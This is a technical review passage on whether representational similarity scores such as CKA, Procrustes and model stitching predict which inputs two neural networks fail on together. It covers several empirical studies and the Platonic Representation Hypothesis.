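A neuron counts as used if some of the task's inputs put it above its threshold and others below, and if the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The slope of the next layer's values changes suddenly at the inputs where such a neuron switches on. A linear map can't remove this change, so the other network must have a neuron that switches on at the same inputs.

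The theorem also guarantees that at least m/d of the neurons match, where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number a network of that design could use and still do the task equally well. For example, if a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task requires 800, at least 80% of the layer's neurons have a counterpart in the other network.

A second theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at the final layer, and no neuron in any of the layers compared is redundant, then the earlier layers compared are strongly aligned too. This holds except for a set of weights that random selection would have zero probability of hitting. Training doesn't choose weights at random, and the paper leaves open whether it could favour the exceptions. The paper also proves an approximate version for final layers that nearly match, but the mismatch can grow at each step back through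 the network, and the paper doesn't calculate how fast in real architectures.

Even if their assumptions hold, the theorems don't establish either claim about shared failure. The second theorem shows that similar outputs imply similar internals, while claim A goes from internals to outputs, so the theorem doesn't rule out two models with identical internals and different readouts. Models that fail on different inputs also have mismatched outputs on those inputs, so the theorem's assumption of similar outputs is least accurate on the failures of interest. The theorem does imply that two networks with no redundancy and different internals must compute different functions. But different functions can still share most of their errors, so this is much weaker than claim B.

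*Contravariance Theory* also implies that raw RSA and CKA scores can mislead. It divides the similarities between inputs into a core that the task requires and a remainder from redundant, rescaled or duplicated features. The core must align under the theory's conditions, but the remainder can dominate the score, and the paper proposes ways to remove it before comparing networks. The theory and the work of Braun and colleagues therefore both imply that a low raw score is weak evidence that two models work differently. A near-perfect linear CKA is more informative, because it guarantees a close Procrustes fit and therefore approximate weak alignment.

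### Which case large models resemble

It is unclear whether large trained models have enough redundancy for their representations to vary freely. *Contravariance Theory* argues that these models probably use a moderate or high share of their neurons. Language models keep improving as developers increase model size, data and computing power together, which suggests that the added neurons are useful. The paper accepts that this needs direct measurement, for example by removing neurons or narrowing layers until performance drops.

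Theiss and colleagues, discussing Cao and Yamins's idea that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, note that developers arguably make models larger as tasks become more complex. The number of solutions then need not shrink, because the extra capacity can make up for the extra difficulty.

Evidence from smaller networks partly supports each side. Raghu and colleagues' image classifier needed only a small share of one layer's directions, which suggests a lot of redundancy. *Contravariance Theory* cites an experiment on image networks trained from different random seeds. Linear maps matched the networks closely just before each nonlinearity but much less closely just after it. So the networks seem to share much of what they compute, even though their full representations differ.

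Large models may well follow the same pattern, with similar task-relevant features but different scales and different amounts of irrelevant activity. Raw similarity scores would then be only loosely related to function. In Transformers, the neuron-by-neuron result does not apply to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, although the theory still predicts weak alignment there. Researchers usually compare language models using residual stream activations, so they should not expect individual neurons to match.

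### Testing compatibility by stitching models together

Model stitching avoids the problem of irrelevant features by testing whether one model can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it further. It works as follows:

1. Take the early layers of one model (the sender) and the later layers of another (the receiver), and freeze the weights of both.
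2. Connect them with a simple trainable layer, usually a linear one.
3. Train only the connecting layer on the task.
4. Subtract the receiver's original error from the stitched network's error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

A penalty near zero means the receiver works about as well with the sender's representation as with its own. The connecting layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could solve the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high.

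"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" reports that networks with the same architecture but different random seeds could be stitched together at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, even though their CKA scores varied and could be as low as 0. The stitching penalty also never exceeded 3 points between an ordinary classifier and a network that learned most of its features without labels, although their CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

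Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric score like CKA can't do. For example, stitching the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000 improved the second network.

The 3z neuron distorts CKA but doesn't change the stitching penalty, because the connecting layer can give that neuron a weight of zero. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two approaches by showing that a kernel-based measure of alignment can bound the error after stitching.

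But stitching doesn't solve the problem of different readouts. Suppose the subject model is the sender, the light model is the receiver, and the task is still to output yes for a dog or daylight. The receiver's readout outputs yes when its second input is positive, so the connecting layer can learn to put x₁ + x₂ + 1 there. The stitched network gets all four photographs right, while each original gets one wrong. The penalty is negative, which suggests excellent compatibility, even though the two originals fail on different photographs. The improvement comes entirely from training the connecting layer, since stitching the light model to itself would produce the same gain.

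In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed a similar problem in trained networks. They made a version of MNIST in which each digit had its own background colour, with every 0 on red, every 1 on green, and so on. One network had learned to classify by colour and another by shape. They could stitch the colour network into the shape network at every layer they tried, and the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

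These two networks would make different mistakes if the colours stopped matching the digits. Given a 0 on a green background, the colour network would answer 1 and the shape network 0. The connecting layer only has to learn which of the shape network's patterns corresponds to each colour.

To rule out any leak of shape information, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour with no digits in them. They stitched it into a network trained on grey digits, and trained and tested the connecting layer on the patches. The stitched network was 100% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the original network on digits. Stitching also worked when ten clusters of random numbers, one for each class, replaced the colour network's representations. Successful stitching therefore shows little more than that the incoming representations separate the classes in a way that a simple layer can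 translate.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that stitching small image networks together worked well when the sender's layer was later in its network than the receiver's, even when the two layers were far apart. They suggest that the connecting layer may find a different representation that happens to give similar results, rather than reproduce the one the receiver expects.

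*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that these failures occur because standard stitching ignores which input changes each model is insensitive to. The colour network, for example, gives the same answer when the digit changes but the background doesn't. The paper proposes a version that accounts for these insensitivities. This version distinguished models that relied on different cues and revealed incompatibilities between ordinary networks and networks trained to be robust.

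A stitching penalty is a difference between two error rates, so it doesn't show which inputs either model gets wrong. Two models that each fail on 100 of 1,000 questions could have a penalty of zero whether they share all 100 failures or none. Bansal and colleagues mention earlier work in which networks trained with and without labels made similar errors, so compatibility and shared errors may often occur together. Checking this requires comparing the models' errors input by input.

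## How well similarity scores predict agreement between models

To test whether models with similar internal representations also behave similarly, researchers usually compute a similarity score for each pair in a set of models, measure how differently the two models behave, and correlate the two measures. The correlations range from about −0.4 to 0.9. The choice of models and behaviour explains much of that spread, so a correlation means little unless both are known.

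### Damage that a score should notice

Ding and colleagues borrowed two requirements for similarity measures from statistical testing. A measure should be sensitive, so that it responds when a change inside a network affects what the network can do, and specific, so that it ignores changes that don't. PWCCA did badly on specificity in BERT, where changing the random seed produced a larger distance than changing the layer.

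To test sensitivity, they took a layer of BERT and deleted its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier on what was left to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier's accuracy, called probing accuracy, indicates how much information about the task the layer still holds. They counted the deletions as detectable once a measure rated the reduced layer as less similar to the original than the same layer in a copy of BERT trained from a different random seed.

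Before any deletion the probing accuracy was 80%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probing accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

A layer that had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing therefore scored as more similar to the original, by linear CKA, than an intact layer from another training run did. Someone using CKA to check whether two models can do the same things could miss a loss this large.

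### Internal distance against accuracy gaps

These tests rest on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues replaced the intuitions with measured behaviour:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some way, such as layer or training seed.
2. Choose the one with the highest accuracy as the reference, A.
3. For every other representation B, compute the internal distance d(A, B) and the accuracy gap |f(A) − f(B)|, where f is accuracy on some task.
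4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

The correlation is 1 if the representations furthest from the reference always have the largest accuracy gaps.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer, BERT | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
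| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer, image classifier | CIFAR-100 photographs (probe) | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
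| Seed and layer, image classifier | House numbers (probe) | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed, image classifier | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

PWCCA has no values for the image classifiers because their layers have more neurons than there were inputs.

The highest correlations come from comparisons across layers or between intact and damaged representations. A BERT layer's depth strongly affects its probing accuracy, so any measure that responds to depth will show a high correlation.

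The fourth row, which is more relevant to shared failures, covers 100 copies of BERT that started from one pretrained model and were fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) with different seeds. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs. On pairs that use the same words but don't follow from each other, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores only on ordinary pairs, yet the scores gave some indication of how models would behave on the unusual ones. An internal measure would need to do this to be useful before anyone has seen a model fail.

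The result did not carry over to models that also differed in their pretraining seed, or to image classifiers trained from scratch. No measure did well on those three tests, which Ding and colleagues offer as a challenge for future measures. They suggest one possible reason is that accuracy varied less in these tests than on the misleading sentence pairs. Another is that it may be harder to account for differences in pretraining and fine-tuning at once.

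Procrustes was the most consistent of the three measures, though not always the best. Ding and colleagues attribute this to how the measures weight strong and weak directions. CCA-based measures ignore differences in strength, the strongest directions dominate CKA, and Procrustes falls between the two. They also suggest that changing the seed mostly adds noise to unimportant directions, which would explain why CCA-based measures are too sensitive to seed changes.

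These correlations all concern gaps in accuracy, which don't show whether two models fail on the same inputs, so none of them measures shared failure. Ding and colleagues used the most accurate model as the reference because two weak models might make different mistakes and have very different representations, yet have similar accuracy. This choice avoids the problem without solving it, since someone who wants a second model as a backup needs to know whether the two make different mistakes.

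### Models that differ only in their seed

In a later benchmark, *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared models' outputs input by input. They tested 24 similarity measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). For each design and dataset, they trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. They computed each similarity score on the last hidden layer.

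They then correlated the scores with the gap in accuracy, as in the earlier study, and with the difference in outputs. They measured the difference in outputs by the share of inputs on which the models gave different answers and by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models assign the same probability to every answer and grows as their probabilities move apart.

The table shows rank correlations for one network design in each field, with differences in output measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. A positive number means that pairs of models with more similar internal representations behaved more alike.

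| Measure | Accuracy gap: graphs | Text | Images | Output difference: graphs | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SVCCA | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
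| Shared nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Range of all 24 measures | −0.29 to 0.42 | −0.38 to 0.35 | −0.18 to 0.36 | −0.18 to 0.63 | −0.32 to 0.56 | −0.41 to 0.45 |

Output differences were easier to predict than accuracy gaps. This makes sense, because two models can reach the same accuracy through different answers. The text column is the closest to shared failure, because it also uses film reviews, which have only two possible labels. On such a task two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so

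share of joint failures = (first error rate + second error rate − share of disagreements) / 2

If two models are each wrong on 10% of reviews and disagree on 12%, they fail together on 4%. So once the models' accuracies are known, a score that predicted disagreement would also predict joint failure. Jensen-Shannon divergence differs slightly from disagreement because it also changes when two models give the same label with different confidence.

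A correlation of 0.5 is still a weak guide to choosing models. If scores and output differences follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, then when two pairs of models are compared, the pair with more similar internals also has more similar outputs about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a correlation of 0.3, this falls to about 60%.

These correlations are also imprecise. With 45 independent pairs, a correlation would need to be about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level. These pairs provide less information than independent pairs would, because each model appears in nine of them.

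Small choices in how to compute a score changed the results. Klabunde and colleagues included two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether each representation is first divided by its overall size. For graphs, the correlation with output difference was 0.63 with this step and −0.18 without it. For text, the version without the step did slightly better (0.49 against 0.40). No measure was reliable across text, images and graphs. With all the tests combined, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

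Another ReSi test used models that differ more. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial clue about the label to the training data. The clue was always correct for one group of models, random for another, and correct part of the time for the rest. They scored each measure on how well it rated models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups, with 1 meaning perfect separation. Linear CKA, Procrustes and RSA all scored 1.00 for graphs and images but 0.38 to 0.47 for text, where the best of the 24 measures reached 0.64.

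Models that rely on such a clue will tend to fail together when it is wrong, so the scores in the image and graph tests did detect a difference that should affect shared errors. Model stitching did not detect a similar difference between Smith and colleagues' colour and shape networks. But the models in ReSi's clue test differed by design in what they had learned to rely on, a much larger difference than a change of seed.

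### Using several layers at once

A more recent method raises some of these correlations. Khandait and Gerken (2026) noted in *From Layers to Networks* that most similarity measures compare one layer of each model, although behaviour depends on all of them. They turn each layer's table of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk that tends to step between similar inputs, then multiply the tables of several layers. In the combined table, a step from one input to another is likely only if some third input is similar to the first in one layer and to the second in the next. This should keep the structure that the layers share and suppress what is specific to each. They then compare two models' combined tables with CKA or with distance correlation, a related measure.

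The new measures did best on the film reviews with SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their correlation with output difference was 0.74, against 0.57 for the best of the 24 older measures. On the same test with BERT, they reached 0.41, below the best older score of 0.56. Their correlation with accuracy gaps was 0.43 on BERT, against a previous best of 0.35, and 0.58 on SmolLM2, against 0.57. On four image classifiers, the best of the new measures had correlations between 0.18 and 0.38.

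Part of the improvement may come from the choice of layers. Khandait and Gerken found that layers spread across the network worked best for predicting accuracy gaps, and the deepest layers for predicting output differences. Anyone applying the method to new models would have to choose layers without knowing which work best.

They also tried the challenge tests of Ding and colleagues. One of the new measures raised the best rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numerical reasoning. (Their table appears to swap the labels of two correlation statistics, so these figures follow the labels of the original study.)

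Linear CKA may have tracked accuracy gaps better for SmolLM2 than for BERT because all ten SmolLM2 models started from the same pretrained model, whereas the BERT models had different pretraining seeds. The correlation between CKA and the accuracy gap was 0.48 for SmolLM2 and −0.06 for BERT. Ding and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with correlations of around 0.5 when only the fine-tuning seed varied and at most 0.24 when the pretraining seed varied too. This explanation is tentative, because the tests differed in other ways and CKA predicted output differences about equally well for SmolLM2 and BERT. If it is right, similarity scores track accuracy gaps best among models with a common ancestor, while people who want diverse models usually look for models without one.

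### Nineteen image models

The highest correlations between internal similarity and detailed behaviour come from a set of quite different networks. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models, including convolutional networks and Transformers, on 20 sets of images. Seventeen sets contained altered photographs, such as silhouettes, sketches and noisy or rotated pictures, and the other three tested new tasks (recognising textures, flowers and faces).

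For each model, they trained a new linear readout on its activations, mostly from the layer before the output, and recorded its answers to held-out images. They then compared the answers of every pair of models using several measures, some based on which classes the models confused and others on which images they got right. One was Cohen's kappa, the error consistency measure, so this experiment measures shared failure much more directly than accuracy gaps do. For each image set, they correlated the models' internal similarity with their behavioural similarity, averaged over all the behavioural measures.

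| Internal measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

These numbers are well above ReSi's for image models. Two features of the design help explain the difference, and both limit what we can infer from the numbers about shared failures.

The first is the readout. Bo and colleagues fitted a new readout to the same activations they compared, in the same way for every model, instead of using each model's own answers. This removes differences in readout, which are the main reason models with similar internals can behave differently. The experiment shows that representations with similar geometry support similar answers with readouts trained in the same way, but it can't show how often two finished models, each with its own readout, fail together. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that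 they presume a particular way of reading out behaviour, and that others could give different results.

The second is that the set includes untrained networks, which have random weights. A score can easily tell these from trained networks, and that alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set has 15 trained and 4 untrained networks, which makes 105 pairs of trained networks and 66 pairs with at least one untrained network. Error consistency averages 0.6 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. A score that gave 1 to every trained pair and 0 to every other pair would have a correlation of 0.92 with error consistency, but it would not help in choosing between two trained models, because it rates all trained pairs the same.

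RSA, CKA and Procrustes, the three measures that correlated best with behaviour, also best separated trained from untrained networks, which suggests that their correlations with behaviour may partly reflect this separation. On the d′ scale, where 0 means no separation, Procrustes averaged 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Linear predictivity did badly partly because a flexible linear map can predict an untrained network's activations from a trained network's. The reported averages don't show separately how well any measure ranked pairs of trained networks, and Bo and colleagues say they focused on coarse distinctions and did not fully explore finer ones.

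In the study, convolutional networks and Transformers also looked clearly different inside but made fairly similar mistakes, at least with new readouts. The soft-matching measure, which pairs up individual neurons, separated the two designs with an average d′ of 1.61, while the best behavioural measure reached only 0.61. This is evidence against the idea that different internals mean different failures, and it strengthens the doubt about ranking similarity measures by how well they separate families of models, as Wu and colleagues did.

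### Judgements of similarity

Researchers can take some of a model's choices directly from the geometry of its representation, without a readout. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used 1.46 million human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people saw pictures of three different objects and picked the one least like the other two. For each model, the researchers found the two pictures whose activation vectors pointed in the most similar directions and counted the third as the model's choice. Guessing would match the human answers a third of the time, and even a perfect predictor could match only about 67% of them, because people don't fully agree with one another.

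How often a model's choices matched people's was almost unrelated to its accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs (a correlation of 0.10) or to its size. Networks with the same architecture differed substantially in how well they matched people if their training objectives differed, but architecture made little difference among networks with the same objective. Models trained on images with captions, or on larger and more varied sets of photographs, matched people better.

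Muttenthaler and colleagues built a second set of triplets from the category groupings of CIFAR-100, so that the odd one out depended on broad categories. On these triplets, ImageNet accuracy did predict the models' scores well. So a capable classifier reliably learns which objects belong to the same broad category, but two equally accurate models can still disagree about finer similarities, such as whether a knife is more like a table or a candlestick.

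An overall score can also hide where models differ. For triplets where the choice depended on vehicles, some networks trained only on ImageNet matched people's choices best, and the image-and-caption models were among the worst. For triplets about animals, ImageNet-trained models did worst. These results compare models with people, so they don't show whether two models make the same unusual choices.

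Muttenthaler and colleagues then used part of the human data to learn a linear transformation of each model's representation. This substantially improved the match with human judgements on pictures not used to learn it, and on two other sets of human judgements. The models therefore already contained much of the information that people use, but the raw distances gave it the wrong weight. A similarity score computed from raw distances would have the same weighting.

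### Language models playing games together

The studies so far rarely compare finished language models of different origins, which are the models people now combine most often. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) did so in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, using 23 openly available models from eight families. They computed linear CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other and averaged the results. This gave 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself, and each pair played eight games.

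Four of the eight tasks were games that measured cooperation. In one, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner had to guess the word. In the others, the models contributed to a shared pot, divided a dollar, or tried to pick a number close to two thirds of the average of their choices. The other four tasks involved writing and brainstorming, and in these two models pooled ideas and then each wrote a final text.

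Pairs with more similar internals cooperated better. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses in the word game than the least similar pairs. The effect was smaller in the other three games, and only a few percent in the number game. Similar pairs also produced less varied writing, though it was no better or worse. Potter and colleagues used a regression that accounted for each model's general tendency to do well or badly. The link remained when they controlled for the gap in general ability, and when they controlled for shared family, shared tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and difference in size.

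This is evidence that an internal score can predict something about finished language models that isn't visible from their family or accuracy. But the outcome it predicts is success at a joint task, and applying the result to shared failure is a guess. Two models with the same word associations would understand each other's hints and might also make the same wrong associations on a test, but Potter and colleagues did not check this. In the shared-pot and dollar games, similarity still predicted the outcome after they controlled for how different the two models' choices were, so the score was measuring something other than a tendency to act alike.

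Uncorrected CKA on about 1,000 texts is inflated for models with thousands of activations per layer, but Potter and colleagues found the same trends with a debiased version. Even so, a low score may be an unreliable sign of diversity. The lowest CKA of all 276 pairs, 0.106, was between the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, which come from the same developer and generation. This pair is an exception, since models generally scored higher with others in their family than with models from other families. A few dominant directions or outlying inputs could cause such a low score, though Potter and colleagues did not investigate. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer makes matching errors more likely on average, so picking the pair with the lowest score could mean picking two closely related models.

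In this study, similarity in the first third of each model's layers predicted cooperation and novelty best. Khandait and Gerken predicted output differences best from the deepest layers, and ReSi used only the last hidden layer. The best layer to compare seems to depend on the behaviour being predicted, and there is no established way to choose it in advance.

### Coarse and fine distinctions

The same measure can have a correlation of 0.9 in one experiment and 0.1 in another without having changed at all. Suppose a similarity score reflects real behavioural differences between models plus some noise that has nothing to do with behaviour. If s is the spread (standard deviation) of the real differences and n is the spread of the noise, the correlation between score and behaviour is

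s / √(s² + n²)

When the real differences are twice as large as the noise, the correlation is 0.89. When they are a quarter as large, it is 0.24. Ding and colleagues found similar values for layers at different depths and for their antonym test, respectively. Comparisons between trained and untrained networks, or between early and late layers, are coarse, with real differences that are large relative to the noise. They show that a measure responds to something real, but not that it can rank models that are all good at the same task.

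Choosing a backup for a capable model means comparing trained candidates that all do well and finding the one that shares the fewest errors with it. Among these experiments, the ReSi models that differ only in seed best match the small differences between such candidates, and even the popular measures had correlations there ranging from 0.6 to below zero. However, models from different developers also differ in data, design and training method. Their errors could therefore differ more, which would make them easier to rank. They could also have larger internal differences that don't affect their errors, which would make them harder to rank.

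A larger probe set will reduce any noise that comes from using too few inputs. It will not help if two models fail on different inputs because their readouts differ and the score ignores the readout. Wald and colleagues trained models to differ more internally, which makes it easier to see whether any effect exists but does not make the score better at ranking models that were not trained to differ.

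A test of the fine distinction would use only capable models with their own readouts and compare internal similarity with error consistency, controlling for accuracy and question difficulty. The similarity score would also have to outperform the simpler method of counting shared failures directly. An internal score is most useful where failures are too rare to count or answers are hard to verify, but those conditions also make it hardest to check whether the score works.

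## Whether converging representations mean shared failures

Similarity scores may be a poor guide for choosing between two models today, even if scores across the field rise as models improve. Many researchers think the strongest models' internal representations are becoming more alike, regardless of who builds them. If they are right, and if similar representations lead to similar mistakes, it will get harder to find two strong models that fail on different inputs.

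### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this idea, that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. They call it the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and models trained on either would recover the same structure behind them.

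"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" draws part of its evidence from 78 image models. Each model was tested on 19 classification tasks and counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best performance on it. The models were then grouped by how many tasks they solved, and the overlap in nearest neighbours within each group was measured on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. However, 49 of the models had the same design and differed in the images they were trained on, some of them synthetic, so the weak models may share fewer neighbours partly because they were trained on very different images.

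The more surprising evidence comes from comparing image models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each pair of models, they compared the layers of one with the layers of the other and kept the highest score. Better models of each kind shared more neighbours with models of the other kind. But the highest score for any pair was only 0.16, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

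They suggest three causes of convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Each task and each training example rules out some representations, so fewer are left for a model that has to handle more of them.
- **Size.** If one representation is best for the training objective, a larger network is more likely to come close to it, whatever its design.
- **Simplicity.** Training favours simple solutions, and they think this tendency grows with size. It resembles the preference for small weights that fixed the representation in Braun and colleagues' linear networks.

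They also work through an idealised case in which the convergence is exact. Some models learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. When such a model has learned perfectly, the inner product between its representations of observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

where P(a | b) is the chance of finding a near b, and P(a) is the chance of finding a anywhere. If a lead appears in 20% of the observations near a dog but in only 1% of observations overall, the value is log 20, or about 3. Two models that learn from the same co-occurrence statistics therefore end up with the same table of inner products, and linear CKA between them would be 1.

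This shows that models converge on the statistics of their data. To conclude that models also converge on reality, Huh and colleagues assume that every observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world, so that images, text and events all share the same statistics. They accept that real observations break this assumption. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". False statements break it too, because a web page can describe an event that never happened.

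### Calibrating scores against shuffled inputs

Larger models can also get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. One of two reasons Gröger and colleagues identify is that larger models are often wider, and uncorrected CKA rises with the number of features per input. In the comparison of image and language models, this ratio ran from 0.19 to 8. The formula for unrelated random layers of equal width gives a linear CKA of about 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest.

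The other reason is depth. When researchers search all pairs of layers and report the best match, two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score and two 80-layer models give 6,400. The highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Gröger and colleagues replaced real activations with unrelated random numbers and found that the best CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

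Their correction works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score in the usual way, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its representation of one picture lines up with the other model's representation of a different picture. Use the same shuffle for all its layers, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search.
3. Do this many times (they used 200 shuffles) and find the threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
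4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose a small pair of models has a raw CKA of 0.44 and a threshold of 0.30, and a large pair has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Both calibrated scores are 0.20, so the apparent rise in similarity came entirely from the higher threshold. If two representations are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the inputs can be shuffled freely, which is not the case if, for example, many of them are frames from the same video.

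Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of image and language models on 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to close neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

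The nearest-neighbour trend survives calibration because chance overlap is only about 0.01, whatever the models' width, so there is little to remove. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between close inputs, and found no agreement after calibration. Different models therefore tend to place the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with this weaker one, which they call Aristotelian.

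Calibration weakens Huh and colleagues' original paper less than it does later reports of convergence, because their main evidence used nearest neighbours and they had found only a weak trend with CKA. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues from the calibrated results that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlation, and that correlations alone cannot establish what a representation stands for. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same calibration method to every measure in its experiments.

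Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why neighbours match when distances don't. They assume each input has a few attributes from a very large set. The Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, is a tourist attraction and part of a transport system. A model represents an input roughly as a weighted sum of its attributes, plus noise. Two models can give "tourist attraction" different weights, which changes the distances, but inputs that share many attributes will still be close together in both. Bangachev and colleagues prove that this holds if the noise and the overlap between attributes are small enough.

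It is less clear how much similarity remains between language models from different developers. In a small 2026 test, one researcher used debiased CKA to compare six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 10,000 texts. Four pairs from different families averaged between 0.05 and 0.11 across layers, and their best-matching layers scored about 0.2. These values are small, but none of 500 shuffles reached them. Two Llama models of different sizes averaged 0.61. Their first layers matched best, at 0.91, probably because the models share a tokenizer. With only one pair from the same family and no large models, the test can't rule out convergence at larger scales. It does suggest that much of the similarity between small models today comes from shared lineage.

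### From convergence to shared failure

Even if representations are converging, it takes three premises to conclude that models will increasingly fail together:

1. As models become more capable, they represent inputs more alike.
2. This includes the inputs that they get wrong.
3. Models that represent an input alike give the same answer to it.

If all three hold, an input that makes one strong model fail will tend to make another fail in the same way. The calibrated evidence supports the claim that models become more alike only in which inputs they represent as near neighbours, and image and language models still disagree about most of those neighbours. The inference from similar representations to the same answer is also weak, because two models can turn similar representations into outputs differently.

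Whether converging models also share failures depends on what they are converging on. One possibility is that better models are approaching an accurate picture of the world. In that case, a model that wrongly says people use only 10% of their brains has not yet reached that picture on this point. Another model may be wrong about something else, and nothing in the hypothesis implies that their errors match.

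The other possibility is that models converge because of what they share, such as training data and architecture. Many web pages repeat the claim about the brain, so models trained on those pages could all learn it. Better training would then make the models more alike and leave them with the same false belief.

A similarity score can hardly distinguish these two possibilities. Suppose, as a toy example, that a model's internal estimate of some quantity is the true value, plus a distortion from data that all models share, plus an error of its own. Let the true values have a variance of 1, the shared distortion a variance of C and the private error a variance of P, and let all three be independent. Then for two such models

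correlation between estimates = (1 + C) / (1 + C + P)

correlation between errors = C / (C + P)

Now suppose that better training shrinks the private error from 0.5 to 0.1.

| | Estimates, weaker models | Estimates, stronger models | Errors, weaker models | Errors, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging on the world (C = 0) | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Converging on common data (C = 0.1) | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

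The estimates become more alike by nearly the same amount in both cases, but the errors stay independent in the first case while their correlation triples in the second. The models also become more accurate in the second case, so someone who looked only at accuracy and internal similarity would miss the rise in error correlation.

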